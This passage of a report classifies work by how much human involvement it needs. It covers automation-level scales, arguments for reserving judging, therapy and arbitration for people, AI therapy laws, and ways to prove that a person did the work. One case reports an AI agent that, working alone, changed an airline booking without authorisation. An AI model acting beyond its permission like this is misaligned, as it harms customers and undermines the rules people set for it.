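# Human-Only, Human-Preferred and Fully Automated Tasks: How to Classify Work by the Human Involvement It Requires, and When to Reclassify It

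## Dividing work between people and machines: the background

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a piece of work a person should do and which a machine should do. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, first for aircraft and control rooms, later for cars, and now for AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps and use tools such as a web browser to carry them out. For most of that time, machines could do only a few of the things people could, so the debate was mostly about ability. AI can now attempt a much wider range of work, and organisations increasingly have to decide which work they will allow it to do and on what conditions.

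### The task as the unit

A job is too broad to classify as a whole, because its tasks can require different amounts of human involvement. In one morning, a lending manager at a small bank might chase an applicant for a missing tax return, read a set of accounts and write a risk assessment, decide whether to lend, and meet a shopkeeper who can no longer keep up with repayments. Software can send the reminder without anyone checking it. AI can draft the risk assessment, though the bank may want the manager to read and sign it before anyone relies on it. The lending decision could be automated or left to the manager, depending on the law and the size of the loan. The bank may well decide that only a person should talk to the shopkeeper.

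A task is a piece of work with its own result that someone can assign and check separately, and a job consists of many tasks. This is close to the definition in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which treats a task as the "smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome". *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) quotes that definition and refines it. In that paper, cutting roof flashing with a saw counts as a task because it produces a piece of the right size, while a random series of movements does not count. Tasks can also contain smaller tasks, each with its own goal, so anyone who classifies work has to choose how finely to divide it.

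Automation can change where one task ends and the next begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, divides work into steps and counts one task for each step that a worker carries out or checks. Any steps that AI has run unattended since the last such point belong to the same task as the next check. In one example, seven steps become five tasks: three steps done by hand, an AI chain of three steps, and an AI chain of one step. If a firm removes a check, the result that somebody used to look at becomes part of a longer chain and no longer appears on the list of things to classify. It seems wiser to draw up that list before automating than to derive it from the finished workflow.

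Economists already analyse work task by task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the standard model, in which a firm compares the cost of doing each task with labour and with capital and picks the cheaper. Tasks therefore pass to machines as AI improves or its price falls. The model reasonably explains the pressure to shift the boundary between human and machine work, but it doesn't address which tasks a firm is allowed to automate.

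### Three categories, and who sets them

A human-only task is one that a person must do, and there must be evidence that a person did it. On a human-preferred task, AI may do much of the work, provided that a named person signs off on the result before it takes effect and the organisation discloses this arrangement. Under full automation, no person decides or approves individual cases, though people may set the rules, monitor the results and hear appeals.

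The law sets some of the boundaries between human and machine work by requiring a person to make certain kinds of decision. Professions set others by holding members personally responsible for work that goes out under their names. Most office work falls under neither kind of rule, so the employer decides. Customers also influence the decision through the terms of their contracts and their freedom to go elsewhere. An employer can require more human involvement than the law does, but not less. For example, a bank that could legally automate its small loans may keep a person working on them because its borrowers want one.

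### From Fitts's list to the driving levels

The history usually starts with air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) presented the work of ten psychologists funded by the US Air Navigation Development Board to plan research on future systems. Its best-known page lists eleven comparisons between people and the machines of the day. People were better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at five: responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

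The group immediately qualified the list, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". That warning has held up better than the list, since software now routinely recognizes patterns, which the group listed as a human strength in 1951.

In a less famous but more relevant part of the same chapter, Fitts set out four roles that people might have in a future system: no operating role, monitoring an automatic system, performing certain critical functions in a semi-automatic one, or keeping primary control while machines analyse and display the data. The group distrusted the monitoring role because people who watch a machine through long quiet periods grow bored and inattentive, and someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They proposed the reverse, with people doing the active work and machines stopping them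 from breaking basic safety rules, such as the rule against putting two aircraft in the same block of space. They presented this as an untested hypothesis and conceded that people did monitor electrical substations.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute. At the highest, the computer does everything and decides whether to inform the person. The important step for sign-off is from level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person stops it in time.

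A single ladder rates the automation of a task as a whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The bank's software might collect and analyse the accounts unaided while the manager still decides whether to lend. Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what the remaining people do, so a designer cannot assume that the rest of the work will stay the same.

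The best-known scale of automation is for driving. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines levels from 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, the automated system performs the complete driving task. Below level 3, the person in the driver's seat is driving even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The same car can operate at different levels depending on which feature the driver has switched on. SAE's summary, *Automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", so a regulator who wants to keep level 3 cars off a motorway has to write a separate rule.

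### Two current scales

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, thought that the driving levels started from the wrong end, with the machine. Their Human Agency Scale starts from the human involvement that a task needs:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: agent and person form an equal partnership and do better together than either would alone.
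- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Levels H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit augmentation, which means tools that help a person do the work better. A higher level is no better than a lower one. The scale applies to tasks rather than whole occupations because tasks within one occupation vary so much. The researchers used it to collect ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts.

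In the study, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do a task for them and, separately, how much collaboration the task would need. Experts rated what the AI agents of the time could do and what level of human involvement was feasible. Workers' wishes and experts' capability ratings were only weakly correlated (0.17), so neither can be used as a substitute for the other.

The expert ratings are imprecise and quickly become outdated. At least two experts judged each task, and their agreement on the feasible level was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so a one-level difference between two tasks is hard to rely on. In early 2025, the experts placed mathematicians among the very few occupations where H5 was the most common level, but AI's later work in mathematics has made that judgement outdated.

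Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves the action |
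| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out work, often in parallel | Control can pass either way, and both see a shared record of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets a failure, a high risk or a need for approval | Requests for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
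| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A strong agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot on a narrow task. Their example keeps the model, the tools and the request the same at every level, so the agent's capability doesn't change. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user runs the research, and the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 3 the agent proposes a plan and redrafts it when the user objects. At level 4 it chooses the report's format itself and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report with analysis and figures.

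Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run, given its tools and setting. A new tool or setting would require renewing the certificate. The test they sketch is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent passes a set threshold. This finds the least help the agent needs, which is close to measuring capability after all.

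### What AI can do and what it may do

An autonomy certificate is the nearest thing in these schemes to a permission, but it applies to the agent, and an organisation needs a rule for the task that still holds when it changes agents. A human-preferred task also requires a named person to approve the result, which level 4 of Feng and colleagues' framework does not guarantee. The user who acts as approver at that level can be another AI system. Even when the approver is human, the agent seeks approval for consequential actions along the way, and the finished result may still go out without anyone having approved it.

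Unlike a scale of degrees, a three-way classification can give staff rules to follow. H3 on the Human Agency Scale describes a working relationship, so nobody can breach it, and two honest observers may disagree about whether a partnership was equal. But staff can follow or break a rule such as "A named person approves the risk assessment before it reaches the lending committee", and an auditor can find out which they did. The classification is less detailed than the scale, however. Its human-preferred category includes both the manager who rewrites half of an AI draft and the manager who reads it once and signs. An organisation can still use the Human Agency Scale to describe such differences within the category, as long as it does not treat the description as a rule.

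A risk rating grades how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Risk is one reason for putting a task in a category, and sometimes a decisive one, but high risk does not always call for a person. Automatic emergency braking deals with one of the gravest risks in ordinary driving, yet it would come too late if the driver had to approve it each time. A letter of condolence to an employee's family carries almost no risk in the usual sense, but many people would think it wrong to leave it to AI.

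The levels of the Human Agency Scale describe performance, in terms of how much human involvement an AI agent needs to do its best, to succeed, or to function at all. They are relevant to performance-based objections, which disappear if AI does the task well enough, but not to principle-based objections, which remain however well AI does it. Moving from the claim that AI can do a task to the claim that it is permitted to do it requires a further premise about who is owed a human decision or who must answer for the outcome. Permission doesn't imply ability either, since a firm can fully automate a task that its AI does badly.

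### The stakes in 2026

Researchers can now run the same task at several levels of human involvement and compare the results. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models in six domains, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining, using a five-level version of the Human Agency Scale. When the person and the AI worked as equal partners, they completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed under full automation. That figure is a best case, and a preset policy determined when the person stepped in and what authority they had, so the results do not show how a hurried reviewer in an office would perform. They suggest, however, that in 2026 removing the person could still lower quality considerably, even in routine customer service.

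Wu and colleagues also found that increasing human involvement beyond equal partnership brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns. In one of their airline cases, the task was to move a passenger to the cheapest economy flights a day later. Working alone, the agent kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without authorisation. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, got approval and made the right change. With the person in the lead, the result was also right but took 50% more turns. Both successful runs relied on a rule, set beforehand by a person, that required the agent to get approval before changing the booking.

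## Human-only tasks: four reasons to reserve work for people

The passenger in the airline case wanted the right seat and had no reason to care who booked it. Most work is like that. For some tasks, though, people object to AI doing the work even if the result would be just as good. They may object for any of four reasons: the human act may be the point of the task, the authority to decide may belong to someone who cannot pass it on, the person affected may have a right to a human decision, or people may need to do the work to learn it. An organisation that marks a task human-only should know which of these reasons it is relying on, because they justify rules of different strength. Many tasks are reserved for people only because AI is believed to be not yet good enough, which is not one of the four reasons.

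### Why "not yet good enough" is a temporary reason

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was one of the first people to argue for permanent limits on the work given to computers. In the 1960s he built ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on the program, recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not let computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions. Computers might sometimes reach "correct" answers, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

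Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, argued that a computer's intelligence would stay alien to some human concerns because it would learn about the world through a different kind of life from a human one. He denied that he had set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become, so his argument should not be read as a prediction that computers would do the work badly.

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. An informed outsider can make good decisions, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never has one. Moor thought people would have to test a computer to know how well it did a task. The tester counts right and wrong answers when the standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, and examines the computer's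 justifications when they are fuzzy, as in marking essays. He cited MYCIN, an early program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

The argument from poor performance is that AI does the task worse than a person would, and by enough to matter. The claim about AI's ability describes particular systems at a particular date. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are "not yet prepared to make", and might never be. Reserving a task because AI can't do it well yet requires a test and a review date, whereas reserving it because AI never will requires an argument that no test result could overturn.

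The fact that people currently do a task better than computers is not always enough reason to reserve it for them. Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of quality.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed a way to tell when a task no longer needs to be reserved for people on the grounds that they do it better. In his "Modified John Henry Test", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill, a program competes against perhaps ten average performers on ten tasks. Expert judges grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person the organisation would otherwise hire. A company with billions at stake in a deal hires first-rate translators, so its program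 has to match the average first-rate translator. The program need not be perfect, because the people it would replace also make mistakes.

### When the human act is the point

Some acts count only if a particular person performs them. A ballot records a citizen's choice, a vow binds the person who makes it, an apology acknowledges the speaker's own fault, and an exam answer is evidence of what the candidate can do. On this argument, if AI produces the same words instead, the act has not happened. An examiner learns nothing about a student from a chatbot's flawless essay, and a better chatbot would not change that. This is the clearest kind of principle-based objection to automation.

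The premise that a particular person must perform the act looks too broad, since institutions already allow stand-ins. Some countries let voters appoint a proxy, and a company's press office often issues its apologies. But a proxy carries out a choice that the voter has made and can still withdraw. A person cannot hand over the choice, the regret or the commitment, but these are a small part of the work involved. For example, someone can use AI to help word an apology, and it still counts as their apology if they mean it.

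Volokh challenges the premise that AI's version of a task is a different act, arguing that we should consider "the output, not the method". If we want compassionate judgments, he argues, we can get them from a judge incapable of compassion. His argument is persuasive where people want the product, but it hardly applies to a vow, whose only output is that somebody is bound by it. An organisation can ask whether the recipient would still want the result after learning that AI produced it. Someone who receives a delivery notice would, but a family that receives a condolence letter might not, although attitudes to such letters could change, whereas the logic of an exam could not.

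### When the authority cannot be delegated

Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Moor drew this distinction between ability and power, and it means that no test of skill can settle who gets to decide. The argument for reserving such decisions runs as follows:

1. Some decisions bind other people only because the holder of an office makes them.
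2. The rules of the office do not let its holder pass the decision to a machine.
3. Those rules are worth keeping even if a machine would decide equally well.

Moor qualified the claim about offices. People can delegate power to computers much as they delegate it to officials, so power is not inherently human. The claim about existing rules depends on the text of each rule, which legislatures can amend. Volokh concedes that Article III of the US Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, is written for human judges, who take oaths and draw salaries. He proposes amending it once AI judging has proved itself. He would promote an AI staff attorney to judge if judges hardly ever needed to revise its drafts, just as a law firm that trusts an associate's briefs stops checking them and makes the associate a partner.

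The argument therefore depends on whether the rules are worth keeping, and the best reason to keep them is responsibility. Moor wrote that "one cannot sue a computer." He concluded only that people have a continuing duty to ask how a computer has shown its competence and why it should be the one deciding, not that computers should never hold power. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results.

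The comparison with a law firm seems weaker than Volokh suggests. A new partner becomes answerable for every brief once the firm stops checking them, but when a court stops checking an AI judge, nobody becomes answerable for the individual judgments. The people who approved the system still answer for it in general. That may well be enough for parking fines, but for a prison sentence the public may reasonably want somebody who can explain the decision and lose office over it.

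Current rules on judging are mostly consistent with this position. Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) accepts tools that support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. The Act's binding provisions class AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, so it requires human oversight. China's Supreme People's Court went further in its December 2022 opinions on AI in the courts. Under these opinions, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, its results serve only as a reference, and the judge bears the responsibility. The ban on AI deciding cases applies however far the technology advances, so it is principle-based in form.

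The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled more narrowly in 2016, holding that an algorithm's risk score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounts the ruling in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and takes it to require a human judge in the loop.

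All three rules reserve the final decision for the judge but let the judge read a machine's recommendation first. A judge who reads an AI draft, agrees and signs it may therefore comply with the rules while doing what is in effect a human-preferred task. To make the decision itself human-only, a court would have to require judges to reach a result before seeing the machine's.

Nuclear launch is the other standard example. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a political statement with no treaty or means of verification. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments address the decision and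 its execution much more than the warning systems whose reports a president might have only minutes to judge. In 1979, Moor remarked that computers were already making part of the decision about whether to launch.

A military planner could object that automatic retaliation would deter an enemy who hoped to kill the leadership first, but nobody could establish that the machine was competent to decide when to retaliate. Volokh's test requires cases to grade, and there is no record of launch decisions made under nuclear attack. Exercises are a poor substitute when one false alarm could start a war. The performance-based objection could therefore hold for as long as nuclear weapons exist, even for someone who sees nothing special in the president's authority.

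### When the person affected has a right to a human decision

This reason concerns what is owed to the person affected by a decision. Beyond a correct result, someone who may lose a benefit or go to prison has a claim to a hearing, reasons, and attention to the details of the case. If only a person can provide these, the person affected may insist on a human decision. According to *The right to human decision*, an analysis of government proposals, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of this right. It usually takes the form of review by a person with the final say.

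Huq's article is the most careful attack on the idea. He argues that the right has content only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the individual. People design and train every algorithm, so a right to any human involvement would be too easy to satisfy. He also limits the discussion to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict from, such as those on welfare and bail. That excludes much of what civil and criminal trials resolve, which people who cite him against human judges should bear in mind.

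Huq then examines four possible grounds and finds none sufficient. One is accuracy, but machines are often more accurate. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments in which machine-led decisions could have cut the proportion of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. Preferring human decisions can also worsen results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes, and the city's hit rate fell sharply.

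Another reason is the value of taking part in a decision about oneself, whether or not it changes the result. Huq objects that the American right to counsel mainly protects the choice of a lawyer who will speak for the defendant, so the law places less weight on personal participation than it seems to. But he admits that he has no complete answer to the view that a state's legitimacy depends on such participation, so someone who holds that view can still defend the claim to a hearing.

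The other two grounds are the quality of the state's reasoning (including whether it treats people as individuals) and wider harms to society. Huq is sceptical about both and would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. In a case he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, who was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the error. On Huq's view, the best remedy is a more accurate check, though many people would still want an official to look into such errors.

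The premise that only a person can provide a hearing has weakened since 2020. Huq was writing about tools that found patterns in data, and he accepted that someone might have a legitimate complaint if such a tool settled a question of values. An applicant can now explain their case to a language model in their own words, answer a follow-up question and receive a reasoned reply. The remaining claim is that being understood matters in itself. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer without consciousness or feeling could know moral facts only superficially. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI adjudication to make the legal system more alienating and harder to understand. Volokh replies that human judges often cannot tell why they believed a witness, and construct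 a persuasive explanation afterwards.

Even if people have a right to a human decision, that right would justify only a duty to offer them a person, rather than a human-only rule, because the holder of a right can usually waive it. Unpredictable Patterns' *Human judgment and artificial intelligence* reports the legal scholar Orly Lobel's argument for something like the opposite right, which would let anyone appearing before a court choose an algorithmic process. A defendant who expected prejudice from the local judge might well choose it.

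### When people need the practice

A profession needs people who can do its work, or at least judge whether it has been done well. If people can learn this only by doing the work, some of it has to go to learners even when AI would do it better.

Some skills do stop being needed. Railways no longer employ men to hammer holes in rock, and nobody trains for it. Judging is different, even under Volokh's own proposal, because his test relies on a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, to say whether the AI's opinions are sound. Those experts acquired their judgment by deciding cases. If AI took over every court, nobody with that experience would replace them, and nobody would be qualified to examine the next version of the AI.

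The claim that learners need live work is less certain. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and a trainee at the bank could assess loans the bank had already decided and compare the results. Where such exercises are good enough, the organisation doesn't need to reserve the real task. They are probably a weaker substitute when the skill is gaining a stranger's trust, as in therapy.

The person harmed by a learner's mistake is often a patient or borrower who gains nothing from the training, which is a reason to keep reserved cases few, low in risk and closely supervised. The need for practice therefore justifies a quota, such as requiring each new lending manager to write their first thirty risk assessments without AI, but gives no reason to exclude AI after that.

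### Schneier's line between fact and judgment

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) suggests separating decisions based on fact from decisions based on judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so anyone would choose the more accurate diagnostician, human or machine. A country's choice of immigration policy depends on values and has no single right answer. In chess, people were once better than computers, then a person and a computer together were best, and now the best computer wins alone. Schneier expects factual tasks to follow the same course, while people keep the fundamental value judgments and machines apply the rules that people have settled.

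This is close to Moor's conclusion that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. It is plausible as a principle for governing a country, but it misclassifies tasks in both directions. An arithmetic exam contains only questions of fact, yet only the candidate may answer them. The tumour example involves a value judgment, because somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one cancer. Huq describes a similar problem with bail algorithms, where the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so whoever sets up the tool has to choose between kinds of unfairness. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues against Moor that values are so intertwined with computer decisions that people cannot keep the choice of values away from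 computers.

Schneier's line also needs a justification. Keith Douglas, commenting on the essay, asked whether the line meant that people are better at judgment, and what should happen when somebody claims that a system is better at an ethical question. The line is temporary if it rests on skill, but it could instead rest on who is entitled to settle conflicts of value, which would make it an argument about authority. Schneier's distinction is most useful before the system runs, when it can prompt an organisation to look for the value choices inside a factual task and have a named person make them.

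### A judge, a therapist and an arbitrator

Criminal sentencing has the strongest claim to being a human-only task. The power to sentence belongs to the judge's office, and the defendant cannot waive the public's interest in having someone answer for the punishment. A sentence arguably also expresses a community's condemnation, so the act of passing it matters as much as the result. These reasons don't apply to summarising transcripts or finding precedents, which AI can do for the judge.

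The greater risk is that the person responsible for a reserved decision ends up only signing what an AI has drafted. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft and either sign or revise it. The expected time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. The referee would keep the legal power to decide, but five minutes is hardly enough to consider a contested case afresh. Exchanging scrutiny for speed may be defensible for unemployment benefits, where delay also hurts people, but in sentencing it would leave the judge with only formal authority.

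Therapy is harder to classify. Weizenbaum opposed machine therapy even if it "cured" people, and pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, which is a prediction researchers could test. The idea that the human act is the point applies more to clients who want another person to know what happened to them than to those who mainly want to sleep through the night.

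The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, sets different rules for AI use in different parts of a therapist's job. A licensed professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping but remains fully responsible for its use. The professional may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions", "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication" or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft treatment plans only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

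In this report's terms, talking to the client is a human-only task. Preparing the treatment plan is close to a human-preferred task but falls short, because the Act requires written notice and consent only when the therapist both uses AI in support work and records or transcribes the session, so otherwise a client may never learn that AI drafted the plan.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". That objection is performance-based, yet the Act has no expiry date and no test that a system could pass. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that the state also aimed to protect the jobs of qualified providers. Protecting jobs may be good policy, but it doesn't show that the task itself needs a person.

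Nevada adopted similar limits in 2025, and five more states passed laws in 2026. The table is based on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | What the law prohibits | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI systems delivering mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals | 1 July 2026 |
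| Maine | AI providing therapy or psychotherapy | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and certain uses of AI by licensed therapists | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional, and use of AI by professionals to make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans | 1 January 2027 |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts all seven states' laws as bans, but Tennessee's law targets false claims about qualifications and seems to allow a chatbot that makes no such claim. Other states require disclosure instead. Quartz (2026) points out that a chatbot can meet Utah's disclosure rules and still count as an illegal therapist in Illinois. California's legislature passed a bill on AI therapy. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the bill's author wanted to allow AI to support clinicians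 but not to practise psychotherapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

The head of one mental health chatbot company told reporters, in a story carried by Newsday, that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back". She has an obvious commercial interest, but such wide use counts against a permanent ban. Clients can waive a right to a human therapist, and no public office is at stake, so the case for reserving therapy rests mainly on safety and quality. These laws should therefore set a date for reviewing the evidence.

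An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties appoint by agreement. The parties chose a particular person to decide, so an arbitrator who asks AI to draft the award has no authority to let it, or anyone else, make the decision. Unlike a criminal defendant, the parties can agree to change that, which is why Volokh recommends arbitration as a testing ground for AI judges. Businesses may prefer a faster and cheaper process, and consumer and business groups could agree in advance on test cases and acceptable results.

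Without such an agreement, much depends on what the AI contributed. If the arbitrator had already decided who should win and why, the AI only helped with the writing. If the AI proposed the winner, it did the part of the work the parties chose the arbitrator to do, even if the arbitrator then agreed with every word. The arbitrator may also find the draft unusually hard to resist. Volokh's imagined AI judge picks the result for which it can write the most persuasive opinion, and a draft produced that way would influence the arbitrator before it reached the parties. A sensible rule would require the arbitrator to record the outcome and the main grounds before requesting a draft, and to tell the parties that AI wrote the draft.

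## Proving that a person did the work

Most rules that reserve work for people are hard to check, because the result can look the same whether or not anyone obeyed. For example, an arbitrator who must record the outcome before asking AI for a draft usually works alone. If the arbitrator asks for the draft first and writes the note afterwards, the parties receive the same award and can't tell. Without a way to check, such a rule restrains only honest people and puts them at a disadvantage, since those who break it save time and risk nothing. The definition of a human-only task therefore requires evidence as well as a rule.

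### Uniqueness, presence and authorship

Proving that a human was involved can mean proving uniqueness, presence or authorship. Uniqueness means that a real person runs an account and isn't also running many others. Presence means that a person was in a room or on a call at a particular time. Authorship means that a person did the work.

Proof that someone is a unique person, or that they were present, does not prove that they did the work. A student can log in to a verified account, pass a face check and paste in a chatbot's essay. A judge can read out in open court a criminal sentence that AI chose, and the people watching won't learn who decided it. A person can also do the work and have no proof of it, as when a novelist works alone for three years and keeps no drafts.

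The proof needed depends on why the task is reserved for people. A petition organiser is counting people, so the main thing to prove is uniqueness, and it hardly matters if some signatories used AI to word their comments. Someone with a right to a hearing needs a person to be present and listening. An exam, or a quota of work set aside for trainees, requires authorship, because it is worthless unless the person did the work. Uniqueness and presence are easier to check than authorship, so it is tempting to treat evidence of them as evidence of authorship.

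| Method | Uniqueness | Presence | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | Yes, if the issuer's checks work | At most when the person enrols or renews | No |
| Live video or face check | Only with a comparison against other users | Partly, since AI can fake video | No |
| Supervised session | Yes, if staff check identity | Yes | Yes, for work done in the session |
| Drafts and activity logs | No | Weak evidence | Some evidence, which a determined person can forge |
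| Signed attestation | Only with an identity check | No | The signer's word, backed by a penalty |
| AI-text detector | No | No | Fallible evidence against it; a pass proves little |

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-developed proposal for proving uniqueness. A personhood credential is a digital certificate stating that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Enrolment includes a step based in the physical world, such as appearing in person or showing a passport. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that establishes one fact and reveals nothing else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and the websites and the issuer cannot use the credential to link a person's activity,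 even if they pool their records.

The design relied on AI being unable, in 2024, to pass as a person offline or to break strong cryptography. Its main use is to limit how many accounts one person can have. A forum can give each holder one verified account, so a user it bans cannot return under new names.

The credential was not meant to prove authorship. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and tell it to deceive people. They argue only that the fraud will be less successful with one profile than with many. They also expect any service that sets no limit on accounts to attract "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI. Expiry dates and repeat checks make a stolen credential less useful, but they do little to stop a holder who willingly lends one and completes every renewal. A service that wanted to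 forbid delegation would have to look for other signs, such as an account active at all hours.

Since 2024, the companies selling these credentials have made delegation easier. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, identifies people by scanning their irises. In 2026 it launched a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The operator of a website that receives a delegated ID can tell that a real person backs the agent, but also has good reason to think that the person isn't doing the work.

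World has since expanded into ordinary services. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported new and expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder, among others, although the company had struggled to persuade everyday users to sign up. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the company's October tools for banks. They combine credentials with agent verification and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. These tools may be all a bank needs to prevent fraud, but they don't show whether its lending manager wrote a risk assessment.

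Even the claim of uniqueness is only as reliable as the issuer. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, recounts how the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted in leaked audio that the company had issued about nine million "Human IDs" but had verified only about one million of the holders as human.

### Supervised and open assessment

Video calls used to be an easy way to establish that a person was present. DiResta describes an employee of the engineering firm Arup who wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with his finance director and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Physical presence is much harder to fake, and it is evidence of authorship if the person does the work during the session and the supervisor controls which tools are in the room. Even then, a candidate may have memorised an answer that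 AI wrote beforehand, which is one reason examiners keep the questions secret.

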